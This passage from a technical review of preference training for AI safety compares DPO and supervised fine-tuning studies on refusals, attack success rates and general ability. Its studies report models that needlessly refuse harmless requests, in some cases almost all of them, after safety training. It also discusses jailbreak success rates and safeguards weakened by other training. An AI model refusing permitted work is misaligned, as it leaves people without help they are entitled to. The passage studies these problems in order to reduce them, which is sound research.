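The average F1 over 17 benchmarks rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after the extra supervised training, and to 0.878 after DPO. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. On prompts alone, DPO raised the average F1 from 0.865 to 0.886.

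The supervised stage helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. On XSTest prompts, which include harmless questions that sound dangerous, F1 fell from 0.936 to 0.867 after the supervised stage, then rose to 0.929 after DPO. On Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, F1 rose from 0.702 to 0.818 after the supervised stage and to 0.846 after DPO. This suggests that training on persistent failures made the classifier too strict and that the DPO pairs from mixed results corrected most of this, though F1 alone isn't enough to confirm this.

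Liu and colleagues didn't compare these pairs with an equal number of pairs from randomly chosen examples, and they don't report the number of DPO pairs or how much results varied across seeds. The gain of 0.014 could therefore come from DPO itself rather than from the choice of examples. It may also not carry over to an assistant, which has to write a good answer instead of choosing a label.

Sorting failures this way is still useful for planning. As the earlier example of refusals showed, a few attempts rarely yield both a good and a bad response when failures are rare. The same is true of prompts that the assistant nearly always gets wrong. At a failure rate of 95%, three independent attempts all fail 86% of the time. Someone else then has to supply the good answer, and supervised training on that answer may be a better first step than DPO.

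### Comparisons at equal size

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured the difficulty of each preference pair by how much more a DPO-trained model favoured the chosen response than its reference model did. They trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, which they treated as the most difficult. For comparison, they also trained it on a random 10% and on the full dataset.

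The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. The model scored 2.57 before DPO.

| Dataset | Pairs in the 10% sample | Smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | about 38,500 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | about 7,700 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | about 6,100 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | about 10,000 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

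Because the two samples are the same size, this is a much cleaner test than Rao and colleagues' comparison. Selection raised the score by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four datasets, but a random sample alone raised it by 14 to 17 points, so the choice of pairs accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The table gives a single score per setting, and a difference of about one point on one dataset could easily be chance, but the agreement across four datasets makes a small real effect more likely.

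The result fits the theory that a model learns little from pairs with wide margins. But Qi and colleagues measured the margins with another model, so they didn't select pairs based on the trained model's own weaknesses. Their ranking also puts pairs with negative margins first, where the measuring model prefers the rejected response. Some of those pairs correct a real mistake, while others are mislabeled.

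Selective DPO, an earlier method, takes the opposite approach and discards pairs that are hard for a trial model to learn. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it matched random selection on one dataset and did worse on the other three. In the safety experiments in *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), models trained with it resisted attacks clearly better than models trained on randomly selected pairs. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate which pairs are worth keeping.

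Zhang and colleagues select pairs for coverage instead of difficulty. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. Two pairs with similar differences probably teach the model similar things, so they look for a set whose differences are large and point in many directions. They select from 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets.

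On Llama-3.2-3B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack was 25.4% before training. It fell to 19.1% with 10,000 random pairs and was still 18.9% with 30,000. With 10,000 pairs chosen for coverage it fell to 4.4%, and with all 259,000 pairs it fell to 2.3%. On the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the rate was 22.8% with 30,000 pairs chosen for coverage, compared with 30.8% for random pairs and 25.6% for the full set. Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed, but the difference on Llama is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

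The models might have become harder to attack simply by refusing more prompts, so the researchers also tested the models trained on 30,000 pairs with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The Llama model refused 12.8% of them before training, 15.7% after training on selected pairs and 16.0% after training on random pairs. Gemma refused 21.8%, 22.3% and 24.4%, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than a tenth of a point for these two models. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a method that uses fewer computing resources lost about one point, whether the pairs were selected or random. In these tests, better selection made the models harder to attack without causing more needless refusals than random selection did.

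This is the clearest evidence that the choice of safety pairs can matter a great deal even when their number stays the same. The method doesn't use information about where the model fails, so the result doesn't show that failure rates should decide the choice. It does suggest accounting for overlap when choosing pairs within a domain where the model often fails. When Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs only by the size of their difference and ignored overlap, the success rate of one attack rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. A company that ranks its logged failures by severity and takes the top few thousand could likewise end up with many versions of the same failure.

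### Better prompts or better answers

A company that repairs a failure usually pays for a better answer as well as selecting the prompt. The better answer might explain the whole improvement. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give this explanation a precise form. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected responses. If the two are drawn independently and training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, the trained model is

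$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model tells users with urgent symptoms to go to hospital 92% of the time, the rejected responses come from that model, and $\beta$ is 1. If 99% of the chosen responses tell the user to go to hospital, 99% of the trained model's responses will too. If the chosen responses are also unfiltered samples from the reference model, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is 1, and the model stays at 92% however many pairs about urgent symptoms the company adds.

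The formula doesn't include the prompt's frequency. This is consistent with the earlier finding that weights lose much of their effect when a model can fit all its examples and trains for long enough.

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Improving the chosen responses consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. When the quality gap was held constant, pairs of higher-quality responses worked better. This gives a developer with a fixed budget a reason to spend more on the chosen responses before paying for a larger set of failed prompts.

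The rival explanation could account for part of the result in *APT*. A reference answer is more likely to be better than the model's answer when the model has failed. If the unselected data includes questions the model answered well, some of its "rejected" responses may be at least as good as the chosen ones. Selecting failures removes many of these misleading pairs, so the benefit may come from cleaner comparisons instead of better-chosen subjects. To distinguish these explanations, Rao and colleagues would have needed random prompts with an equally large quality gap between the two responses.

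But good answers alone don't explain their mathematics result. When they trained on the same chosen answers with only supervised learning, the score fell from 34.1 to 32.6. The DPO loss without the supervised term raised it to 36.5. In coding, supervised learning worked about as well as the full method. The model had already seen many of these reference answers during the first fine-tuning, which may be why training on them again didn't help in mathematics. Pan and colleagues' finding is compatible with this, since they varied the quality of the rejected responses but did not remove them.

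*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating prompts from answers. It starts from about 64,000 existing preference pairs. A small network takes the current model's DPO loss on each pair and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which tends to be low when the model fits the pair badly. With probability $1-w$, the model generates eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair. Training then multiplies the old pair's loss by $w$ and the new pair's loss by $1-w$. The network learns during training whether to give more weight to the old or the new pairs.

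With Llama-3.1-8B, the method won 47.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after generating new responses for 58% of the prompts. It won 42.6% with a random half of the prompts and 46.1% with all of them. All three versions generated new responses in the same way, so response quality is less likely to explain the differences. Choosing prompts by how badly the model fits them therefore seems to have helped, although the random version also had somewhat fewer new pairs.

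The source and weighting of the responses had a larger effect. Ordinary DPO trained on the old pairs had a win rate of 18.2%, compared with 43.8% for DPO trained on newly generated responses. When Yang and colleagues kept their choice of prompts but gave the old and new pairs equal weight, the win rate fell to 39.3%. Their method's gain over DPO on new responses was also smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, with a win rate of 49.1% compared with 48.3%. Their benchmarks measure helpfulness and the main results are single scores, so the results can't show whether choosing prompts this way would make a model safer.

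### Filtering the pairs

If the chosen answer matters this much, a developer needs to check it before training. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose two filters as part of a method for fixing a released model without changing its parameters. The method places 50 trained vectors in front of every input, which adds 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's parameter count. They first train the vectors to imitate a safer model, then use DPO with the safer model's response as the chosen one and the original model's as the rejected one.

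A scoring function $S$ gives each response a risk score, with higher numbers meaning more risk. A pair stays in the data only if

$$|S(y_l)-S(y_w)|>\tau_{\text{margin}} \quad\text{and}\quad S(y_w)<\tau_{\text{winner}}.$$

The margin filter removes pairs whose responses are about equally safe. It would remove many of the pairs in which both responses are refusals, which lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The second filter removes pairs whose chosen response is too risky, even if the rejected one is worse.

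Because the margin filter uses an absolute value, it can accept pairs in which the rejected response is safer than the chosen one. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the risk limit for the chosen response is 0.3, a pair with a risk of 0.28 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one passes both filters. A company should require $S(y_l)-S(y_w)$ itself to exceed the margin.

Arif and colleagues report that the patch reduced toxic output, gender bias and harmful answers in several model families, and brought them close to the safer models it imitated. Supervised training alone gave limited safety gains, and DPO alone made the text less fluent. They trained only the added vectors, so the balance between the two stages may differ when a developer trains the whole model. The results also can't show whether choosing prompts by failure rate helps, because a safer model supplied all the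 good answers.

The risk margin comes from an outside grader, while the implicit reward gap of Qi and colleagues measures what a model has learned. When a pair has a large risk margin and a small reward gap, one response is clearly safer but the model doesn't yet favour it. Such pairs look like the best candidates for repairing a failure, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

Filtering can also change the sampling weights by accident. Suppose the company collects 10,000 candidate pairs on self-harm and 10,000 on tool use. If 4,000 of the first group and 8,000 of the second pass the filters, tool use ends up with twice as many pairs. The domains where good answers are hardest to get tend to lose the most pairs. The company should apply its weights to the pairs that pass, and collect more in domains where too few do.

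### Failures on a benchmark and failures in use

The failures in these experiments differ from those users encounter. Rao and colleagues found failures on questions from the training data, each with a reference answer to guide the judge. A live conversation has no reference answer and often depends on several earlier messages, a system prompt or an attached file. Complete, self-contained questions also can't test whether a model asks for an important fact that the user left out.

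Benchmarks also contain far more failures than ordinary traffic. The judge in *APT* marked 71% of the training answers as failures. If an assistant failed in one in 1,000 conversations, the company would need about 42 million conversations and a perfect grader to collect as many failures as Rao and colleagues did. In practice it would have a few hundred real failures in a domain and many near-copies or synthetic variations, which would make overfitting more likely.

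The scores also depend on the proportion of unsafe cases. Liu and colleagues deliberately made about 39% of their training examples unsafe. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.88 when 40% of the test items are unsafe, but only 0.02 when 0.1% are. A change that improves the benchmark score could therefore affect users mainly by causing more false alarms.

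A benchmark also cannot show how much a failure matters in a particular product. Its designers decide how many questions to include on each subject, so a company that weights its domains by the number of benchmark failures copies those decisions into its training data. Williams and colleagues' comparison of difficult prompts with replayed traffic already gave a reason to doubt this kind of weighting.

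Benchmark failures are still useful for studying how training responds to different kinds of preference pairs. The advantage of diverse pairs over redundant ones may well carry over to failures in deployment, but the weights probably won't, because they depend on how often users raise each subject and how badly the deployed model handles it.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments used failure rates from deployment to set DPO sampling weights. No published controlled trial appears to have compared such weights with uniform weights on the same number of pairs.

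A company with the necessary logs could compare three ways of dividing preference pairs among domains: by traffic share, equally, or by weights based on failure rates and severity. Every training run would start from the same model and use 100,000 pairs, with the same people or models writing the chosen answers and the same filters. The equal split is an important comparison because it gives rare domains much more data than traffic shares would, without requiring failure rates.

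A further set should use the failure-based weights but assign them to the wrong domains. In the earlier four-domain example, self-harm might get the share meant for everyday chat, and tool use the share meant for self-harm. If this shuffled set reduced expected harm as much as the correctly matched one, matching weights to failures would have contributed nothing. Without this control, an improvement over weighting by traffic share might only mean that the model benefits from a more varied mix of difficult subjects.

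The company would also have to decide which prompts to use within each domain. A logged failure about chest pain and a random prompt about chest pain would get the same sampling weight, but the model may learn different things from them. The main trial should draw prompts at random within each domain, so that only the weights differ. A second trial could then keep the weights fixed and replace the random prompts with logged failures.

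Each version needs several training runs. If chance makes the failure rate on urgent symptoms vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a drop from 8% to 6% would be weak evidence of an improvement. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.6 points, and the same drop would be hard to explain by chance.

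The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. The grader that found the original failures shouldn't be the only judge, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader without getting better for users. The company could use replay to check all the runs before release, then give the best run of each version to randomly assigned users. Both versions should run in the same weeks, because failure rates drift even when the model doesn't change.

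The company would need to grade about 2,550 conversations on urgent symptoms for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 8% to 6% at the 5% significance level. If such conversations are 1% of traffic, that means about 255,000 conversations of every kind. It would need more to detect a small rise in failures elsewhere. If the overall failure rate is 0.12%, detecting a change to 0.10% takes about 430,000 graded conversations per version. A large developer has that much traffic within days, so the main expense would be the repeated training runs and the grading.

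## Experiments on side effects: needless refusals, lost safeguards and general ability

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a developer who measures only harmful answers can mistake a useless model for a safe one. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. After ten updates of 32 examples each, three of the models refused at least 96% of harmless prompts, up from between 10% and 29%. The other two passed 80% after 30 updates.

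A company that adds emergency pairs to a large mixture is unlikely to go that far, but it could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Most of the detailed evidence on how to avoid this comes from supervised fine-tuning. Results for DPO are fewer and less consistent.

### The share of refusals in supervised training

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe how they overcorrected a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model and then repaired it. Before safety training, the model refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests. They first expanded their set of harmful prompts, which gave them 1,539 examples of refusals, and kept the general data at 200 examples. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

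They then raised the general data to 1,700 examples, about half of the mixture, which cut over-refusal to 23.5%. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so they increased the examples of helpful answers from 145 to 280, repeating good answers about crises. Over-refusal fell to 11.8%. The first drop was large, but the second was from eight refusals to four among 34 harmless prompts, which could easily be chance.

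To study the share of general data more carefully, Menezes and colleagues kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and trained six models with general shares from 10% to 60%. The model with a 10% share refused 11 of the 34 harmless prompts, compared with three at 40%, two at 50% and four at 60%. Models with shares up to 30% refused all 16 harmful test prompts, while those with higher shares refused 14 or 15. They recommend a share of about 40%, but call the result exploratory because they trained only one model at each share.

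The scan also changed the total amount of training data. With the number of other examples fixed, a 10% share means about 200 general examples and a 60% share about 2,700, so the last model trained on more than twice as much data as the first. A company limited to 100,000 preference pairs would have to remove targeted pairs to make room for general ones, and the scan didn't test the effect of doing that.

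Refusals make up about half of the mixture at Menezes and colleagues' recommended setting, but Zbib and colleagues found that much smaller shares were enough. Among the mixtures they tried that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, they looked for the one that caused the fewest needless refusals. That mixture had only 5% refusals for four of the five models and 20% for the fifth, Fanar.

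The starting models probably explain much of this difference. The Arabic-capable models already refused between 70% and 86% of harmful prompts, while the Portuguese model refused almost none. Even when trained on the same mixture, with 5% refusals, ALLaM refused 92% of harmful prompts and Fanar only 79%. A developer therefore can't copy a safety share from another model, and the best share will probably change as its own model improves.

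### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

General data consists mostly of obviously harmless requests, so it gives a model little practice with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program. Needless refusals are most likely on these requests because they resemble harmful prompts. Coverage theory predicts the same for subjects close to a targeted domain.

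In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a supervised training set with 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless near-neighbours. They selected prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, some of which people can interpret. They kept the features that were more common in safety data than in ordinary instructions, then chose prompts that covered as many of these features as possible for their length.

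For the harmless half, a language model rewrote a prompt until a safety classifier flagged it. The same model checked that the prompt was still harmless and answered the harmless part while avoiding anything risky. The team used the full set to train a Llama model that had no earlier safety training, then repeated the run with 2,400 examples of only one kind. The table gives averages over several benchmarks.

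| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe responses | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless near-neighbours only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with near-neighbours halved the needless refusals but raised the rate of unsafe responses by about two percentage points. Because all three sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference. The comparison covers only the two extremes and the midpoint, so it can't show which ratio is best. The 27.7% rate of needless refusals is still high, though the benchmarks consist of prompts designed to provoke them.

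The choice of near-neighbours also affected needless refusals. When Li, Yu and colleagues selected prompts by features that a language model had judged to be related to safety, needless refusals rose from 27.7% to 39.1%, while unsafe responses stayed at 4.4–4.5%. On a Qwen model, needless refusals rose less, from 15.9% to 18.8%.

The different kinds of near-neighbour may also need separate tests. WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 examples, also includes harmless prompts that look harmful. The Llama model trained on it needlessly refused 6.4% of the prompts in XSTest and 48.7% of those in FalseReject, another over-refusal benchmark. After training on the 2,400 examples, the rates were 34.8% on XSTest and 10.5% on FalseReject, so a developer who used only one benchmark would have misjudged the results on the other.

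For the company with the medical failure, useful near-neighbours would include questions about headaches after a poor night's sleep, chest soreness after exercise and vomiting from a mild stomach bug. The answers should give ordinary advice and mention the signs that would make the problem urgent. The best source of these questions is deployment traffic, where graders can also mark needless refusals and needless advice to go to hospital as failures.

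Someone has to check that these prompts are harmless. A reviewer who checked a sample of 200 synthetic near-neighbours from Li, Yu and colleagues accepted 91% of them. At that rate, about 675 out of 7,500 prompts would be unsuitable. Some of the rejected prompts might only be too bland to be useful, but a real emergency mistakenly included as a harmless case would train the assistant to repeat the failure that the company is trying to fix.

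The prompts also need to cover the ways users write. Zbib and colleagues trained on formal Arabic and then tested their selected supervised models on Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals). Refusal of harmful prompts rose by 5 to 13 percentage points, but no model reached 90%, and three stayed below 55%. Llama's needless refusals rose from 49.6% to 57.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because the grader was less accurate on Arabizi and the prompts were synthetic. Still, a test only in formal Arabic would have missed the problem.

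### DPO runs with opposite effects

The Portuguese team had tried DPO before its safety fine-tuning, but all three attempts failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. The first used preference pairs from an existing Portuguese collection. The second used the model's own harmful responses as the rejected ones and good refusals as the chosen ones. The third used about 28,400 pairs from another group. Menezes and colleagues give detailed figures only for the second attempt.

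After 153 updates with $\beta=0.1$, the model in the second attempt ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts and none of four prompts from its own training set. The DPO loss compares two complete responses, but what the model generates depends heavily on whether its first few words begin a refusal.

The logged rewards show how both results are possible. The chosen refusals had an average reward of 0.85, so their log-probabilities rose by about 8.5, making a typical refusal nearly 5,000 times as likely as before. If its original probability was one in ten billion, it would still be only about one in two million. The harmful response in a typical pair became about a sixth as likely, but the model could produce many other harmful responses instead.

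This failure is weaker evidence against DPO than Menezes and colleagues suggest. The margin has no maximum, although they call 1.0 perfect, and at 1.03 the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is still 0.26, more than half its starting value. The model might have changed with longer training or a higher learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning later raised the refusal rate to 97.2% on 218 harmful prompts, but that run used a newer version of the model and different data. The failure does show that a developer can't judge a repair by the training margin.

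In the Arabic study, DPO did change behaviour, but in different directions. Zbib and colleagues ran it after supervised fine-tuning, with 10,000 pairs on harmful prompts and 10,000 on harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one complied. For harmless prompts, the first version of the data paired two helpful answers, and the second paired a helpful answer with a refusal. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

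| Model | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, helpful answer against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured |
| Llama | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
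| Qwen 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

After DPO, Fanar and Llama refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, while both Qwen models refused fewer of each. ALLaM's refusal rate fell by about four points on harmful prompts and barely changed on harmless ones. Every model was trained on the same data, so nobody could have predicted these directions from the data alone.

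Comparing the last two columns suggests that marking refusals as bad answers may not be enough to cure over-refusal. Pairs that preferred a helpful answer to a refusal lowered needless refusals by about one point in two models, left them unchanged in one, and came with a three-point rise in Llama. The harmless pairs came from a general preference collection, so they probably included few prompts that resembled harmful ones, and the models would rarely have refused their prompts anyway.

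Chance may explain some of the variation. Two Llama runs with the first version of the data differed only in the order of the examples in the file, and the training software then reshuffled those examples. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. Zbib and colleagues ran each DPO setting once, so they can't separate the effect of the model from chance.

The automatic grader adds further uncertainty. In a balanced sample of responses that people also labelled, it found refusals on 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones, while people found 23.3% and 76.7%. A response that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt can also be harmless. Of 44 such responses, people judged 25 harmful, and the rest were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused answers.

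Whether any of these changes is an improvement depends on how common each kind of request is and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that, out of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain harmful requests and 2,000 contain sensitive but harmless ones like those in the test. With the second version of the data, DPO would make Llama refuse about three more harmful requests and 186 more harmless ones. It would make Qwen 7B refuse 96 fewer harmless requests, but also three fewer harmful ones. If the developer considers failing to refuse one harmful request as bad as 40 needless refusals, it should keep the supervised version of both models.

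The formula for expected harm should include needless refusals as a type of failure with its own severity. If a company leaves them out, its measured harm can fall while the assistant gets worse for most users.

### How the construction of pairs affects refusals

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, give the clearest example of DPO pairs that cause over-refusal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones, using answers that began with reasoning about a set of safety policies. The resulting model refused 8.2% of harmless XSTest prompts.

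They then made preference pairs in a common way, by sampling several responses to each of 3,000 new safety prompts and having a safety classifier pick the best and the worst. After DPO on these pairs, the model gave safe responses 100% of the time, but its rate of needless refusals rose as high as 48.2%. The chosen and rejected responses both followed the safety policies closely, so there was little difference for the model to learn from.

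Razin and colleagues had found the opposite effect with pairs of two safe responses, which made their models refuse fewer harmful prompts. The difference may come from how the pairs were selected. A safety classifier that ranks two acceptable answers will tend to prefer the more cautious one, so the pairs may have consistently taught only caution. If so, a developer whose pairs contain no real failures can tell that they don't teach the model the intended distinction, but not whether they will make it refuse more or less often.

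To get clearer contrasts, Kumarage and colleagues used another model to write misleading statements that led the fine-tuned model into unsafe reasoning, and used the results as rejected responses. DPO on these pairs raised the share of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2% on real unsafe prompts from WildChat, but only from 96.0% to 97.0% on BeaverTails, the source of the training prompts. Needless refusals more than doubled to 19.3%, which is much lower than 48.2% but still high. They describe no harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones in the preference data, and including some might have reduced these refusals. Such a large increase isn't inevitable, since 30,000 safety pairs raised needless refusals by at most about three percentage points in the DOG-DPO tests.

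Who writes the chosen refusal may also matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two kinds of safety pair for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model made by the video company Bilibili. In one, a person wrote the chosen refusal. In the other, the model wrote it after a system prompt told it to refuse. They report that the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while the self-generated ones avoided both problems.

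They attribute this to the low probability the model assigns to human wording. When training raises the probability of a token with probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If most tokens in a human-written refusal have probabilities near 0.05, the push is strong at almost every word. In a self-generated refusal, most tokens after the first few might have probabilities near 0.9, so the push on them would be about a tenth as strong. The update would then mostly affect whether the model refuses, with less effect on its general style.

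Li, Zhang and colleagues give no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the difference is unknown. The method also needs a model that can write a good refusal when instructed to. For urgent symptoms, the assistant may not know which combinations are dangerous, and its answer could be fluent but wrong. A sensible compromise might be for the assistant to draft the answer with a clinician's notes in the prompt, and for the clinician to then correct only the errors.

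### Safeguards lost during other training

Training a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts can also make it refuse too few harmful ones. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained only on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, more than a quarter of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. Zbib and colleagues' results are more worrying for DPO, because three of their models refused fewer harmful prompts after training even though half of the preference pairs favoured refusing them.

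Supervised fine-tuning on safety data can weaken a model's existing safeguards. Kumarage and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which already had extensive safety training, on the original short answers from public datasets. Half of the examples were safety prompts, but the share of safe responses to WildChat prompts fell from 95.5% to 59.4%. When they fine-tuned the model on the answers that reasoned about policies instead, the share was 96.5%. Both runs used the same number of safety examples, so the difference came from the quality and form of the answers.

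General preference data can also weaken safeguards. Goodfire's *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on the Dolci and Tulu 3 preference sets raised general scores but weakened refusal of harmful requests. Goodfire sells the tool used for this analysis, so an independent replication would be useful.

Ordinary preference labels could easily have this effect, because people who compare chatbot answers usually prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Suppose 1% of a company's 70,000 general pairs have a refusal as the rejected response. That gives 700 pairs that discourage refusing, more than the 500 self-harm pairs the company might have under its old traffic-based weights. Most of the 700 may rightly discourage needless refusals, but those with harmful prompts would directly counteract the safety pairs.

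A classifier can find such pairs easily, because it only has to detect refusals among the rejected responses. People can then read the prompts, keep the pairs where the refusal was needless, and remove or reverse the others. Removing every pair with a rejected refusal would be a mistake, since those with harmless prompts are some of the best available evidence of over-refusal.

### Which general abilities the studies tested

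The tests of general ability in these studies are narrow, and several of them could not have detected much damage. The table lists the reported scores before and after the relevant stage of training.

| Study | Training | General tests and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues | Supervised | Conversation 2.54 to 2.67 out of 10; instructions 27.8% to 22.2%; classification 45.0% to 45.1%; three school and professional exams near chance |
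| Li, Yu and colleagues | Supervised | Knowledge 68.4% to 66.9%; school mathematics 85.7% to 83.8%; harder mathematics 57.3% to 55.2%; science questions 87.8% to 88.4% |
| Kumarage and colleagues, Qwen | Supervised, with policy reasoning | Five MMLU subjects 75.8% to 60.5% |
| Kumarage and colleagues, Mistral | DPO | Five MMLU subjects 34.5% to 33.1% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | DPO | In-house average 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 |
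| Zbib and colleagues | Both | None |

The Portuguese model scored at about the level of random guessing on its three exams before safety training, so the exams couldn't have shown a loss of knowledge. Its drop in following instructions may be real but is hard to interpret, because all the reported scores on that test are multiples of 1/36. This suggests that the test has 36 prompts and that the model failed only two more of them than before.

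Li, Yu and colleagues' training set contained no general data, and their model lost about two points on three of the four tests. They measured this loss on a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, whereas their safety results come from models without that training. The trade-off between safety and ability within a single model is therefore unclear.

The large loss in Qwen suggests that a high share of general data is not enough to protect general ability. The 5,000 general examples made up half of the training set, yet the model lost 15 points on five MMLU subjects, and 20 points when it trained on the original short answers. The grader counted an answer as correct only if it gave one clear letter, so a change in how the model answered might account for part of the drop, but users would notice some such changes too.

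The DPO results look milder. In the Index model, writing improved from 2.469 to 2.593 and open-ended answers from 2.695 to 2.735, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe knowledge and reasoning as essentially unchanged. The test had just over 300 prompts across five categories, too few to confirm or rule out a small loss of knowledge. Their mixture also included writing and instruction-following pairs, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of the safety pairs.

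None of these tests covers tool use, long documents or multi-step agent tasks. Coding appears only as a small category in the Portuguese conversation test, where the model scored close to the minimum. A developer of a current assistant would need to test all of these, since customers may depend on them and the published experiments give almost no indication of how they would be affected.

### Setting aside room for neighbours and general data

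A company can plan its mixture so that new failure pairs don't crowd out everything else. If it wants general data to make up a share $g$ of the mixture, and it has $T$ targeted pairs and $N$ near-neighbours, the number of general pairs should be

$$G = \frac{g}{1-g}\,(T+N).$$

In its overcorrected version, the Portuguese team used 1,684 refusals and helpful answers but kept only 200 general examples. Maintaining the earlier general share of 49% would have taken about 1,600. The general share can also shrink gradually in a deployment loop if each release adds pairs for newly discovered failures while the set of general pairs stays the same.

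If 70% of a set of 100,000 pairs is general data, 30,000 pairs remain for targeted pairs and near-neighbours. The company might start with 20,000 pairs that repair failures and 10,000 near-neighbours spread across the same domains. None of these experiments supports that exact split for DPO, so the company could train small models with 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 near-neighbours, holding the general pairs fixed, and compare needless refusals and dangerous answers in each targeted domain.

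The near-neighbour pairs should change between rounds. An assistant that answers questions about headaches sensibly may start sending every user with a headache to hospital after it trains on emergency pairs. Near-neighbour pairs collected only from the old assistant would not include that new mistake as a rejected response. The company could first run a small training trial on the emergency pairs, use the trial model to answer harmless questions, and include any needless alarms as rejected responses in the full run.

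## What developers report from deployed products

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have described retraining their products with data from live use. None compared two sets of DPO sampling weights, and most of the training they describe in detail was reinforcement learning. Their accounts are still useful because they cover models that people were using and include some mistakes that would not have shown up in a small experiment.

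### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Eight of the 15 versions of Meta's AI characters came after the public launch. DPO played only a small part in their training, and Meta relied on reinforcement learning for most of the improvement.

In each week-long live trial after the launch, Meta randomly gave users either the new version or its predecessor. It measured breadth, the average share of days on which a user chats, and depth, the amount of activity among those who chat. The best versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. Five of the eight versions raised breadth by clearly more than chance would explain. Both models served users in the same week, so changes in traffic can't explain these gains.

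However, the tests compare whole versions. Version 9 introduced image generation, and Meta reports that this feature raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only baseline. This appears to be the version's overall 1.73% rise, so readers can't tell how much of it came from the new feature and how much from better training. Version 10 let characters send images without being asked, which Meta calls the main reason for that version's rise of about 2.1%.

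General ability fell sharply in the early versions and then mostly recovered. The table compares three versions with the Llama model Meta started from.

| Test | Starting model | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
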